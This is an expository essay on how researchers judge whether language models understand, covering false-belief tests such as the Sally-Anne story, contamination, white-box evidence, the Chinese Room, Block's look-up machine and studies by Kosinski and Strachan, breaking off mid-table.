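# Assessing understanding in AI systems with psychological tests and with access to their internals

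## What is being assessed and what kinds of evidence there are

People judge one another's understanding from what they say and do, and psychologists have turned that everyday practice into standardised tests. Researchers now give many of the same tests to AI systems, especially large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Unlike psychologists studying a child, they can also read the numbers inside the system while it works, change some of them, and look up what went into its training. People still disagree about whether either kind of work can show that a machine understands anything.

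Much of the dispute concerns a story about two girls and a marble. The story has many versions, and a simple one follows.

> Sally has a marble. She puts it in a basket, covers the basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne takes the marble out of the basket and puts it in a box. Sally comes back. Where will she look for her marble?

Suppose a researcher types this into a language model and the model outputs "in the basket". The answer is correct, since Sally did not see the marble move, but what it shows about the model is much less clear.

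The story comes from developmental psychology. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, adapted a puppet play by Wimmer and Perner to test whether autistic children can work out what other people believe, and compared them with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome. Leslie (2000) explains that to answer correctly, a child must take into account that Sally wants the marble and that she has a belief about its location that Anne has made false. A child who keeps track only of the marble will point to the box. Children pass by about the age of four, according to Leslie (1994), and psychologists take this to mean that they attribute a false belief to Sally. This kind of task is called a false-belief test. Theory of mind is the wider ability to explain and predict what others do from what they think and want.

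A correct answer to the Sally story is stronger evidence of understanding from a child than from a model, mostly because of what the tester already knows about children. A four-year-old has probably never heard the story before, and has the same sort of brain as adults, who will explain, if asked why they chose the basket, that Sally doesn't know about the box. A model's training text very probably contains the story many times, with the answer. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, adds that children receive orders of magnitude less input than a language model and probably have a different structure, so a psychologist can trust the test for children and still doubt a machine that passes it. He compares the machine to a motion detector that plays a recording wishing passers-by a nice day. Ignoring the recording isn't rude, though ignoring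 the same words from a person would be, because people care about the process that produced the words as well as the words themselves.

### How a language model is made and run

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters such as whole words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each number into a vector (a long list of numbers that can be thought of as encoding the token's possible meanings) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier in the text to each vector. For example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal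 and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

The last layer outputs a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. If the Sally story ends with "Sally will look for the marble in the", the model assigns some probability to "basket", some to "box", and a little to everything else. Ordinary software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. A tester can read the answer from the finished text or compare the probabilities of the two continuations, as Ullman does.

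A model computes with two sets of numbers that are easy to confuse. The weights, also called parameters, are the model's billions of permanent settings. The activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input. If we rename Anne "Tom" and run the story again, many activations change while the weights stay the same.

The weights start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them using a huge collection of text. At each position the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and the procedure computes a penalty, usually −log *p*. The penalty is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, about 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and very large if it gave a probability near 0. The procedure then changes all the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this an enormous number of times. AI researchers once tried to write down by hand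 everything a machine would need to make sense of a text. *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*, a 2021 Quanta Magazine column by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes how they gave that up and let models learn by predicting words. So if a model contains anything like a rule about absent girls and baskets, the rule came from training rather than from a programmer.

After training a model on prediction, developers train it on examples of instructions with good responses, and then on feedback. Human raters mark which outputs they prefer, and a further procedure makes outputs of that kind more likely. Many recent models have also been trained to produce intermediate "reasoning" tokens before the answer. The International AI Safety Report (2026) attributes a growing share of recent progress to these later stages and to the extra computing power that models use while generating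 their output. The later stages complicate assessment because any of them may have included questions very like the ones in the test.

It also matters what exactly took the test. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a trained system with its weights frozen; the same system with access to the internet, tools or a person who supplies helpful prompts; and the system and helper considered as one unit. They also point out that some commercial products look like a single system but route each query to one of several models. Here, "model" means the trained system, and "harness" means the ordinary software around it that manages its prompts, memory and tools. A correct answer about Sally that depended on a web search is evidence about the model and harness together, and possibly not about the model at all.

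### What a psychological test is

A psychological test consists of items, a rule for scoring them, and an inference. In a false-belief test, the items are stories like Sally's. The scorer gives credit for the right prediction, often only if the child can also say where the marble really is, which shows that she followed the plot. Psychologists then use the score to draw an inference about a construct, a trait or ability that they want to measure but cannot observe. In this case the construct is theory of mind.

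The difficulty lies in inferring understanding from a right answer. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, an October 2026 paper, takes two conditions for a sound test from the psychologists Quesque and Rossetti. The task must force test-takers to separate another person's state of mind from their own knowledge of the facts, and the tester must be able to rule out simpler explanations of a right answer, such as learned associations or keyword matching. Sally's story is designed to meet the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on who is taking the test.

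Psychologists check such explanations with control tasks. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes one that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally photographs the ball in its original place, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to predict where the ball will be in the picture. The picture is out of date in the same way as Sally's belief, and the task is meant to be just as hard, but it doesn't involve anyone's thoughts. If autistic children failed this task too, their failure on the original story might have little to do with understanding minds. Psychologists rely on work of this kind to interpret children's scores, and the same interpretation does not automatically apply to a model's score.

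Even for people, the inference is contestable. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a consensus that the false-belief test captures an essential part of theory of mind, but also a continuing debate about what mental work is needed to pass it. A single result is also weak evidence in either direction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses an old distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on one occasion. A child may fail the Sally question because its wording confuses her. A model that has had only the first stage of training may assign the higher probability to "basket" but be unable to reply in the format the tester requires.

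Giving a model a test designed for children changes the test, because children usually watch dolls or puppets act out the scene, whereas a model reads a text. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, note that a viewer can choose which parts of a scene to attend to, while a reader assumes that the writer mentioned each detail for a reason. A sentence added to close a gap in the story can therefore give the reader a hint or mislead them.

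### Behaviour, internal structure and history

An assessor has three places to look for evidence, which correspond to distinctions that Chen and colleagues draw between a system's performance, its internal properties, and its origins and history. (They also discuss subjective experience, but there is no accepted way to measure it.)

Behaviour is everything the model outputs, including its answers when someone rewrites the story so that Sally watches through a window, or asks where Anne will look. It is the easiest evidence to collect and the only kind that psychological tests use. Hu and colleagues point out that a model can match people's answers without matching the computation people use to reach them. They think much of the disagreement about theory of mind in models comes from researchers who mean the first kind of match arguing with researchers who mean the second.

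White-box access is the ability to read and change a system's code, weights and activations, and it lets researchers study internal structure, whereas an outsider sees only inputs and outputs. Keller and Eisenmann note that functional brain scans typically resolve cubes of 27 cubic millimetres, each of which averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, while a researcher with a model's weights can record every activation exactly. She can also alter an activation halfway through the Sally story and see whether the model's answer changes from "basket" to "box". However, most of the numbers inside a large model still have no explanation that a person could follow. Many of the best-known models are also closed, so only the company that built the model has white-box access, and everyone else can only send it text and get text back.

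History covers how the system came to be as it is: who wrote which parts of the code, what text it trained on, what feedback it received, and what its developers changed after release. It matters even when the answers are right and the internals are open to inspection, because a right answer can come about in very different ways, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

A correct response may be programmed. Hu and colleagues imagine an engineer who hears of the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead passes by touching its own forehead rather than the reflection. The engineer writes a rule that makes a robot raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes, but this does not show that it recognises itself or that the test is worthless for children. Similarly, a developer could add a line of code to the harness that answers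 the question about Sally by finding the first container in the story and outputting its name.

A correct answer may be memorised. Hu and colleagues describe a multiplication program that is only a table of questions and answers. Whenever it fails on a new pair of numbers, someone adds that pair to the table. Its score rises year after year without any change in its method. They suspect that something similar can happen with commercial models, whose developers may keep updating them with items that researchers have shown they fail. The presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data is called contamination.

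The model may instead work out the answer using a procedure that also gives right answers for cases it has not seen before. Ullman's example is a machine that gets a hundred small products right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score would be over 99 per cent, but the one failure is the informative result, because a general method of multiplying would have given the right answer.

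Behaviour alone can separate these possibilities only if the test items are new to the model, and whether an item is new depends on what the model was trained on. This is the main reason for needing the third kind of evidence, the training history. Inspecting the internals helps, but a store of remembered answers is hard to recognise in a network with billions of weights. The training history is not enough by itself either. A model may have seen the Sally story a thousand times and have learned, from it and from many novels, a procedure that works for any character who leaves a room. Similarly, most adults recall 7 × 8 from memory but calculate 213 × 261, so having memorised some answers does not show that a person cannot multiply.

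### Two questions

The first question is whether tests made for people can tell us anything about machines. One reason to try them is that psychologists have long studied subjects who cannot simply explain what they know. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, presents the methods they devised for infants, animals and patients with brain injuries as a toolbox for evaluating AI. In Ullman's paraphrase, the psychologist Michal Kosinski argues that if models pass the standard tests, we must either accept that they have theory of mind or reject that conclusion and re-examine the tests, perhaps even scrap them. Ullman thinks there is a third option, because what a score means depends on what else we know about whoever produced it. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about law. A high mark in the bar exam is good evidence that a graduate understands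 the law, partly because relevant experience and an ability to handle new cases usually come with it. A language model with the same mark has no experience of legal practice and may lack the ability to generalise that the exam picks up in people. This seems right, but the assessor still has to find out which of the assumptions behind a human test fail for a given model, and how badly.

The second question is what access to a system's internals adds. In a false-belief test, it might reveal whether the network represents where Sally thinks the marble is separately from where it really is, and whether the output depends on that representation. Doll play and questionnaires can't show this about a child. An assessor who found such a representation would still have to decide how strongly this supports a claim of understanding. That depends on whether understanding consists in doing well across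 enough cases or in having the right internal structure, and philosophers disagree about which it is.

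## Deciding what would count as understanding before testing

Because of this disagreement, two assessors can accept the same facts about a language model and still differ over whether it understands Sally. More testing won't settle this, because they will interpret the same results differently. An assessor therefore has to say what she means by understanding before she chooses a test.

Chen and colleagues offer a framework for deciding what would count as understanding. They treat every claim about understanding as an answer to the question "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the target it may or may not understand. On a model-based account, the answer depends on what S has inside, such as a representation of how the parts of T are related. ("Model" here means an internal representation, not a language model.) On an ability-based account, it depends on what S can do, such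 as predict T or work out what would have happened if things had been different. Someone can combine the two accounts or add a requirement about history or experience, for example that nobody fully understands grief without having felt it. Chen and colleagues don't argue for any one account, and they think that "understanding" may have several legitimate senses.

### Two programs that predict how far things fall

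Their main example compares two programs that output how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP finds the time in a table of measured falls and outputs the distance next to it. EQUATION calculates *d* = ½*gt*², where *d* is the distance, *t* is the time and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air resistance, which slowed the falls measured in LOOK-UP's table. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76 per cent.

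Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who accept these figures but disagree about what they mean. Dr Benchmark thinks that performance on the test is at least part of understanding, so LOOK-UP, which scored seven points higher, understands falling objects better. Dr Decode prefers EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP contains only separate facts. A programmer who wanted predictions for the Moon could change the value of *g* in EQUATION, but would have to replace every entry in LOOK-UP.

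But an ability-based account doesn't have to favour LOOK-UP. If we ask both programs about a fall of 2.5 seconds, and LOOK-UP's table has no entry for that time, EQUATION outputs 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP outputs nothing. If the relevant ability is predicting falls in general, including new ones, EQUATION has more of it despite its lower score. So Dr Benchmark can reach Dr Decode's conclusion without looking inside either program, as long as she chooses the right test. Requiring experience doesn't help rank the programs, since there is no reason to think either feels anything. Requiring a certain history might favour LOOK-UP if its entries came from real falls, but whether history matters to understanding is a separate dispute.

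The two accounts are harder to reconcile in other cases. Chen and colleagues mention a system trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, although its predictions implied a street map with impossible streets. An ability-based assessor could say the system understands how taxis get around the city, at least for ordinary journeys, while a model-based assessor has a good reason to say it doesn't.

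Each account also has its own problem. The right internal structure might have no effect on behaviour. We would hesitate to say that someone understands Newton's law of gravitation if she keeps misapplying it, even if a scan showed that her brain encodes the law. An ability-based assessor has to decide how far to generalise from the behaviour she has seen. If EQUATION accurately predicts how objects fall in a vacuum, it may understand falling objects in general or only those in a vacuum. Looking inside the system is one way to find out, so white-box access is useful even to Dr Benchmark.

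### When a score is only evidence

Performance may be what understanding consists in, or it may only be evidence of understanding, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. Chen and colleagues think researchers often leave it unclear which they mean. On a model-based account, a test score can only be indirect evidence about what is inside the system. On an ability-based account, the score is usually still only evidence, because the ability covers far more cases than the test.

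The difference matters when someone looks inside the system. Suppose a researcher inspects a program that scored 83 per cent and finds a table. Dr Decode would treat this as nearly decisive evidence against understanding, while Dr Benchmark would treat it as a reason to expect failures on times that aren't in the table. If Dr Benchmark then tested the program on a great many new times and it got them right, she would have no objection left, though Dr Decode might still have one.

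Chen and colleagues turn the framework into a procedure with five steps. Applied to Sally and Anne, it might go like this.

1. **Specify the system.** The assessor chooses one version of a language model, with its weights frozen and no web search.
2. **Specify the target.** "Other people's minds" is too broad for a story about a marble. "What characters in short written stories believe when they have missed an event" is more manageable.
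3. **Choose an account of understanding.** If it is ability-based, she lists the behaviour she expects: the right prediction for Sally, a different one if Sally watches through a window, and perhaps a correct explanation. If it is model-based, she says what she expects to find inside, such as a representation of where Sally thinks the marble is, separate from where it really is. She also decides whether to require a particular history or any experience.
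4. **Compare the evidence with the claim.** Suppose the model gets 38 of 40 stories right, and all 40 are about objects that someone moves between containers. On an ability-based account, this is a sample of the ability, and a narrow one. On a model-based account, it is indirect evidence, and weak if the model could output those answers without tracking what Sally believes. The assessor can collect more evidence or go back and narrow S or T.
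5. **Make the claim.** The 38 right answers might support "this version usually predicts where characters will look for moved objects". They don't support "language models understand people".

The third step is the easiest to skip, but an assessor who skips it can see the results first and then choose whichever account gives the answer she wanted.

### One standard for people and machines

The case for judging machines by behaviour usually starts from how we judge one another. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the usual modern version, the Turing test,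 a judge tries to tell a machine from a person.

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that a machine would equal a brain only if it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. He pointed out that the same is true of other people, and that instead of arguing about it we adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He thought that on reflection Jefferson would accept an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

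Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine about a sonnet that opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. This kind of examination is much harder to prepare for than a fixed list of questions, because each question depends on the last answer.

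In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) state the behavioural standard more explicitly, defining functional understanding as performing a task at least as well as a human expert. They ask readers whether understanding can be attributed to Z, an imaginary chatbot that has open code and weights, excels on every test anyone will ever devise, and seems to have no experiences. Readers who say yes accept the functional definition. Goldstein and Stanovsky think that readers who say no are treating consciousness as necessary, and they offer a second definition that requires it. They don't claim that either definition is the true one. As an example of the functional approach, they quote the philosopher Michael Dummett, who thought that if a robot used language just as people do, we could credit it with implicit knowledge of what words mean "with as much right" as we credit a person.

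The functional definition seems too generous when applied one task at a time. A pocket calculator multiplies at least as well as any expert, so it would count as understanding multiplication. Requiring success on every possible test, as in Z's case, avoids this problem, but no assessor can give them all.

Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, defends holding machines and people to the same standard. To the common complaint that a language model only strings words together according to probabilities, he replies that a brain, described the same way, only fires neurons, yet almost everyone agrees that the firing produces meaning. We can describe both at the lowest level or judge both by their output, but it is unfair to do one for machines and the other for people. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the low-level description settles the matter, but it doesn't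 show that the two low-level processes are equally good at producing meaning.

A more direct objection is that we don't judge people by behaviour alone. In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) points out that when someone says she is in pain, we also know that she has a nervous system, a body that can be injured and a childhood in which she learned what pain is. If a machine said the same thing, we would have to infer its pain from the words alone. Ullman's doubts about giving machines the false-belief test rest on a similar contrast between people and machines.

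Shared biology can't be essential, though. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), asks us to imagine Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. If we then found that their psychological mechanisms were very different from ours, it would be crude chauvinism to decide that they weren't intelligent. A shared nervous system gives us a reason to expect that another person reached her answer in much the way we would. We lack that reason with Martians, but years of varied dealings with them make up for it. So we can use the same standard for what counts as understanding in people and machines, and still ask for more evidence from a machine than from a child.

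Konigsberg goes further and argues that Turing's standard has held AI research back for seventy years. He thinks that because Turing treated behaviour as sufficient evidence of intelligence, the field has benchmarks that record correct outputs but no way to tell whether a system reasoned or remembered. He compares this with behaviourism, the school that restricted psychology to observable behaviour for much of the first half of the twentieth century. The psychologists who broke with it learned to draw conclusions about inner processes. In 1971, for example, Shepard and Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object at different angles. Response times, which a record of right and wrong answers would have left out, rose in a straight line with the angle, by about one second for every 60 degrees, as though people were turning the object in their heads at a steady speed.

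The example is a good one, but response times are behaviour too, so it supports collecting richer behavioural evidence at least as much as it supports looking inside the system. Konigsberg himself calls behaviour indispensable and objects only to treating it as sufficient. The historical charge also seems too strong, since Turing wanted his oral examination to expose rote answers, and researchers have been reading the internal states of neural networks for years. The charge better fits people who see a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark and conclude that the model reasons.

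### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published what is still the best-known argument that behaviour is not enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a locked room. People outside pass in messages in Chinese, and the man uses a rulebook to find which Chinese symbols to pass back. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer also only manipulates symbols by rules, and that running a program can therefore never be enough for understanding.

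Kim's *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* names three replies by critics. One, the systems reply, holds that the man is only part of the system and that the whole room understands Chinese. This reply in effect changes S. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors, so that he contained the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply respond that the man's awareness may not be decisive, because his memorised rules could sustain an understanding that he can't report.

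The robot reply is that the room lacks contact with the world, which cameras and arms would provide. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach the man as more symbols, and he wouldn't know what they showed. In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle pictured the man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes arranged like those neurons. He thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood anything, though many of his critics don't find it obvious.

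Kim argues that the Chinese room owes much of its appeal to how AI worked in 1980. Someone wrote the book's rules in advance, and its symbols are related only in the ways the rules state. The man using the book has no idea whether he is answering a question about geography or grief. Kim says a modern language model differs in both respects. Its weights come from training, and related words acquire related positions among its vectors. Kim cites a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, in which researchers found a representation of the board. He also cites preliminary evidence that some models can report on concepts that researchers insert into their activations, although the best model did so only about 20 per cent of the time.

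In *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*, Defays (2026) also draws on the Othello result and concludes that language models have a weak form of referential understanding, the kind that links words to things. Another of his examples comes from Thibaut Giraud, who asked a model trained only on text to draw a sheep with simple graphics commands and got a recognisable one. This example is less convincing than the Othello result because the training text may well have included code for drawing animals.

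These findings make it harder to picture a language model as a man with an arbitrary phrase book. They don't refute Searle, and Kim doesn't say they do. Searle's conclusion was about any program, so the book could contain the weights of a modern model. With enough paper and time, the man could do the multiplications by hand and pass out the model's answer without learning any Chinese. Kim also grants that a system can track the structure of something without grasping it, as a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat. Deciding how much internal structure would justify a claim of understanding requires better evidence than a thought experiment can give.

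Searle's Chinese Room argument does not help an assessor decide which of two models will cope with a new kind of story. LOOK-UP and EQUATION are both programs, so if Searle is right, running either one is not enough for understanding.

### A machine that answers from a table

Block argues for the more modest conclusion that at least one kind of internal process rules out intelligence, however good the behaviour is. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly having thought or reason.

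Block begins by strengthening the view he wants to attack. Human judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore removes the judge from the view, so that it defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type.

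Block then describes a machine with this capacity. A large team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and outputs its second sentence. When the person types again, the machine finds the conversations that match all three sentences so far and outputs the fourth sentence from one of them. It will reply sensibly to whatever anyone types for an hour, but Block thinks it still has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine with a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but is only passing each one's moves to the other.

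How large would the table be? Take a conversation of just 100 tokens, about 75 English words, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000 possibilities at each position, so the number of sequences is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The figure of 10⁴⁷⁰ overstates what the machine needs, because most of those sequences are gibberish and it could store just one reply for each thing a person might type. But even if the person types only 50 of the 100 tokens, and only ten tokens would make sense at each point, there are 10⁵⁰ possible inputs, about as many as there are atoms in the Earth, and an hour's conversation is far longer than 100 tokens.

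None of this damages Block's argument, which only requires the machine to be logically possible. His opponent claims that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly. If that were true, nothing could have the capacity without being intelligent, so a single imaginable exception, even a machine too big to build, is enough to refute the claim.

Goldstein and Stanovsky object to look-up tables on different grounds. They argue that language allows infinitely many meaningful texts and any physical memory is finite, so some text must eventually defeat the table. But Block's machine only has to last an hour, and only finitely many conversations fit into an hour. For a longer test, he says, the programmers could in principle make a longer table. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that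 it lacks intelligence. If that were right, a behaviourist could agree with Block that the machine isn't intelligent. But Block stipulates that the machine replies sensibly to everything for an hour, so the fault would have to appear after the hour, or in some feature of the conversation other than whether the replies are sensible.

How much the table machine counts against the Turing test also depends on what the test is for. In a later essay, Block describes Turing as wanting a definition of intelligence that would apply to both people and machines, and the table machine is a counterexample to such a definition. Rapaport points out that passing can instead be a sign of intelligence. A sign can sometimes mislead, and the table machine is then just a very strange case where it does.

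An assessor cares about how likely such cases are. No real model has room for a table of whole conversations, so one that replies sensibly to a wide range of new text must be doing something else. It might still fall well short of understanding, because a model could combine stored answers to common questions with shortcuts such as Weizenbaum's key words, which take up very little room. A test is also much smaller than a conversation with no set topic. A table with forty entries would be enough to pass a test that consists of forty published stories about Sally.

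## Giving a model a psychological test made for people

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, also used forty stories, but they were new, so a table of published answers would not have helped the models. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021, and the models had learned from text collected before September 2021.

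Besides writing new items, an assessor who gives a model a human test has to choose the test, fix the wording and settings, decide how often to run it, score the answers and find people to take the same items. A mistake at any of these steps can make the model pass or fail for reasons that have little to do with theory of mind.

### Choosing a test and writing new items

Psychologists regard theory of mind as a group of connected abilities, so one kind of task may not be enough to test it. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used five: false-belief stories, a test of irony, a hinting task (such as working out what a friend wants when she remarks that the room is hot), "strange stories" in which someone says something that isn't literally true, and a test of faux pas, which are remarks that offend by accident.

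Even tasks that look alike can give different results. In an unexpected-transfer task, such as Sally's, someone moves an object. In an unexpected-contents task, a container holds something other than what its label says. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) found that the Chinese model GLM4 did well on unexpected contents and badly on unexpected transfer. Kosinski found a correlation of 0.98 between the two tasks across eleven models and suggested that both depended on a single ability. But most of those models scored zero or close to it on both tasks, which makes a high correlation easy to get. The best model he tested also solved 90 per cent of one kind and only 60 per cent of the other.

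Most human tests are public, so a model's training data may include them. For every published test in their battery, Strachan and colleagues wrote extra items with the same logic and different details. A lower score on the new items would have suggested that a model had memorized the published ones. On the hinting task, one model scored higher on the new items, but so did people. The new hints were easier, which the researchers knew only because they had given both sets to people.

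But changing the details leaves the plot intact. Strachan and colleagues admit that their check is weak for false-belief stories, which are so regular that a model could learn one shortcut for all of them. Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, rewrote each story twice, once with new names and objects and once as a completely new scenario that kept only the point of the original. Some of their stories were second-order, meaning that the question is about what one character thinks another believes. Keller and Eisenmann report that large models such as GPT-4 passed the original second-order story but not always the rewritten ones. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a published reply to Kosinski, ask for tasks with radically different patterns from those in the existing literature. This demand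 is reasonable but hard to meet, because a story with a very different pattern may no longer be the test that psychologists checked on children.

### Wording, settings and repeated runs

A model may answer the same question differently depending on how the assessor asks it. Kosinski gave his models an unfinished sentence, such as "John will look for the cat in the", and recorded the next word. Van Duijn and colleagues asked open questions, as they did with children. One version of GPT-3 did far worse in their tests than in Kosinski's, and they think the format was probably the reason.

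Much smaller differences, which no psychologist would worry about when testing a child, can change a model's answer. Ullman at first reported that GPT-3.5 had got a question wrong, and later traced the error to an accidental double space in his prompt. With a single space, the model gave the right word a probability of 58 per cent and the wrong word 36 per cent. With the double space, the wrong word's probability rose to 53 per cent.

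The temperature setting controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature of zero, the software picks the most probable token, so the output hardly varies. Kosinski scored his models at zero, and for some examples he also collected 1,000 completions at a temperature of one to estimate how probable each answer was. Strachan and colleagues used OpenAI's models through the chat website, where the company controls the settings.

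A model can also pick up clues from earlier questions in the same chat. Strachan and colleagues put all the items of a test into one chat, and GPT-3.5 made more mistakes on the early irony items than on the later ones. Kosinski and van Duijn's team each avoided this by starting a new chat for every question. Both procedures are reasonable, since people also remember earlier questions when they take a test, but scores from the two aren't interchangeable.

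Repeating a test shows how much a model's answers vary. Strachan and colleagues held fifteen separate chats for each test and treated each chat as an independent observation, to compare with about fifty people. But fifteen chats with one model are more like one forgetful person answering fifteen times than like fifteen people. They all come from the same weights and the same wording. More runs make the estimate for that wording more precise and leave every other wording untested. With 1,000 completions, for instance, the margin of error around a probability of 50 per cent is

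1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031,

or about three percentage points. Ullman's extra space moved an answer by seventeen. An assessor with a limited budget would usually learn more from ten wordings run a hundred times each than from one wording run a thousand times.

### Scoring the answers and finding people to compare

Kosinski had models complete unfinished sentences, so a program could score most answers from their first word. This is quick, but the program marks some answers wrong that are not clearly wrong. In one story, a detective finds a container, and a model predicted that he would think it held "valuable evidence" instead of naming bullets or pills. Kosinski counted such answers as failures and noted that a further question might have turned some of them into passes.

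Open answers need human raters. Strachan and colleagues used five, each of whom scored one whole test and a fifth of another, and the raters agreed on more than 95 per cent of the answers that two of them had scored. Ideally a rater doesn't know whether a person or a model wrote the answer, because someone who expects models to fail may read an ambiguous reply less generously. (A chatbot's style often gives it away.)

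The published scoring rule may also not suit the people taking the test. In the faux pas test, a participant has to agree that somebody said something they shouldn't have. Several people refused, saying the speaker had only forgotten and so had done nothing wrong. Strachan and colleagues therefore based their main score on a different question, about what the speaker knew.

They would not have noticed this without a human group. Their experiments included 1,907 people, after they excluded thirteen who hadn't answered the questions or seemed to have used a language model to answer them. Van Duijn and colleagues tested 73 children aged seven to ten. Kosinski had no human group of his own and compared his models with average scores from a review of 178 studies of children. Those studies used different stories and, in most cases, an easier scoring rule, so the comparison is only approximate.

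### Kosinski's stories and their controls

One of Kosinski's stories is about a bag of popcorn with "chocolate" on its label. Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label and doesn't look inside. The model has to complete one sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, and another about what she tells a friend she has found. The right answers are "popcorn" and "chocolate".

A model could get both right by assuming that characters in such stories are always mistaken. Kosinski therefore added three controls in which Sam's belief is true. In one she looks inside the bag first, in another the label is correct, and in the third a cousin tells her what the bag contains and she believes him. He also wrote a reversed version of all four scenarios, with chocolate in the bag and "popcorn" on the label. Each of the eight scenarios has two sentences to complete, and a model solved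 the task only if it completed all sixteen correctly. A model choosing between the two words at random would do this about once in 65,536 (2¹⁶) attempts.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the forty tasks, about the same as six-year-olds in the earlier studies. GPT-3.5 and the last of the GPT-3 models each solved 20 per cent, and the smaller and older models solved none. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), the journal version, gives the same figures.

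In Kosinski's first version of the study, which had no controls, that last GPT-3 model solved 90 per cent of the tasks. Its score fell to 60 per cent after he revised the stories and to 20 per cent after he added the true-belief controls. The model had seemed to perform as well as nine-year-olds but now performed worse than three-year-olds, though the sixteen-answer rule exaggerates the drop. GPT-4's score fell only from 95 to 75 per cent.

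Kosinski also fed GPT-4 some stories one sentence at a time. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. Once John had put the cat in the basket, GPT-4 gave "basket" a probability of about 100 per cent as the place where John would look. After Mark moved the cat, the model changed its answer about the cat's actual location to "box", but its prediction of where John would look stayed the same.

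Kosinski thinks that some of the answers probably came from memory or superficial patterns, but that some may have come from tracking what the characters believed. He argues that even a model that remembered similar stories would need something like theory of mind to adapt them to the controls. Pang and colleagues doubt this. The training text and the human feedback both come from people who have theory of mind, so a model might learn the patterns those people produce without having the ability itself. Kosinski's controls don't rule this out. A model can't pass them with a crude rule such as "the character is always wrong", but it could with a more detailed set of patterns. Pang and colleagues also suspect that developers trained newer models on theory-of-mind tasks, because the scores rose so suddenly. The sudden rise is weak evidence, since GPT-4 improved on its predecessors in many ways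 at once.

### A wrong failure and a wrong pass

Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, whose weights the company Meta has published. Compared with people, the models scored as follows.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | near perfect, like people | near perfect, like people | near perfect, like people |
| Irony | higher | lower | lower |
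| Hinting | higher | no clear difference | lower |
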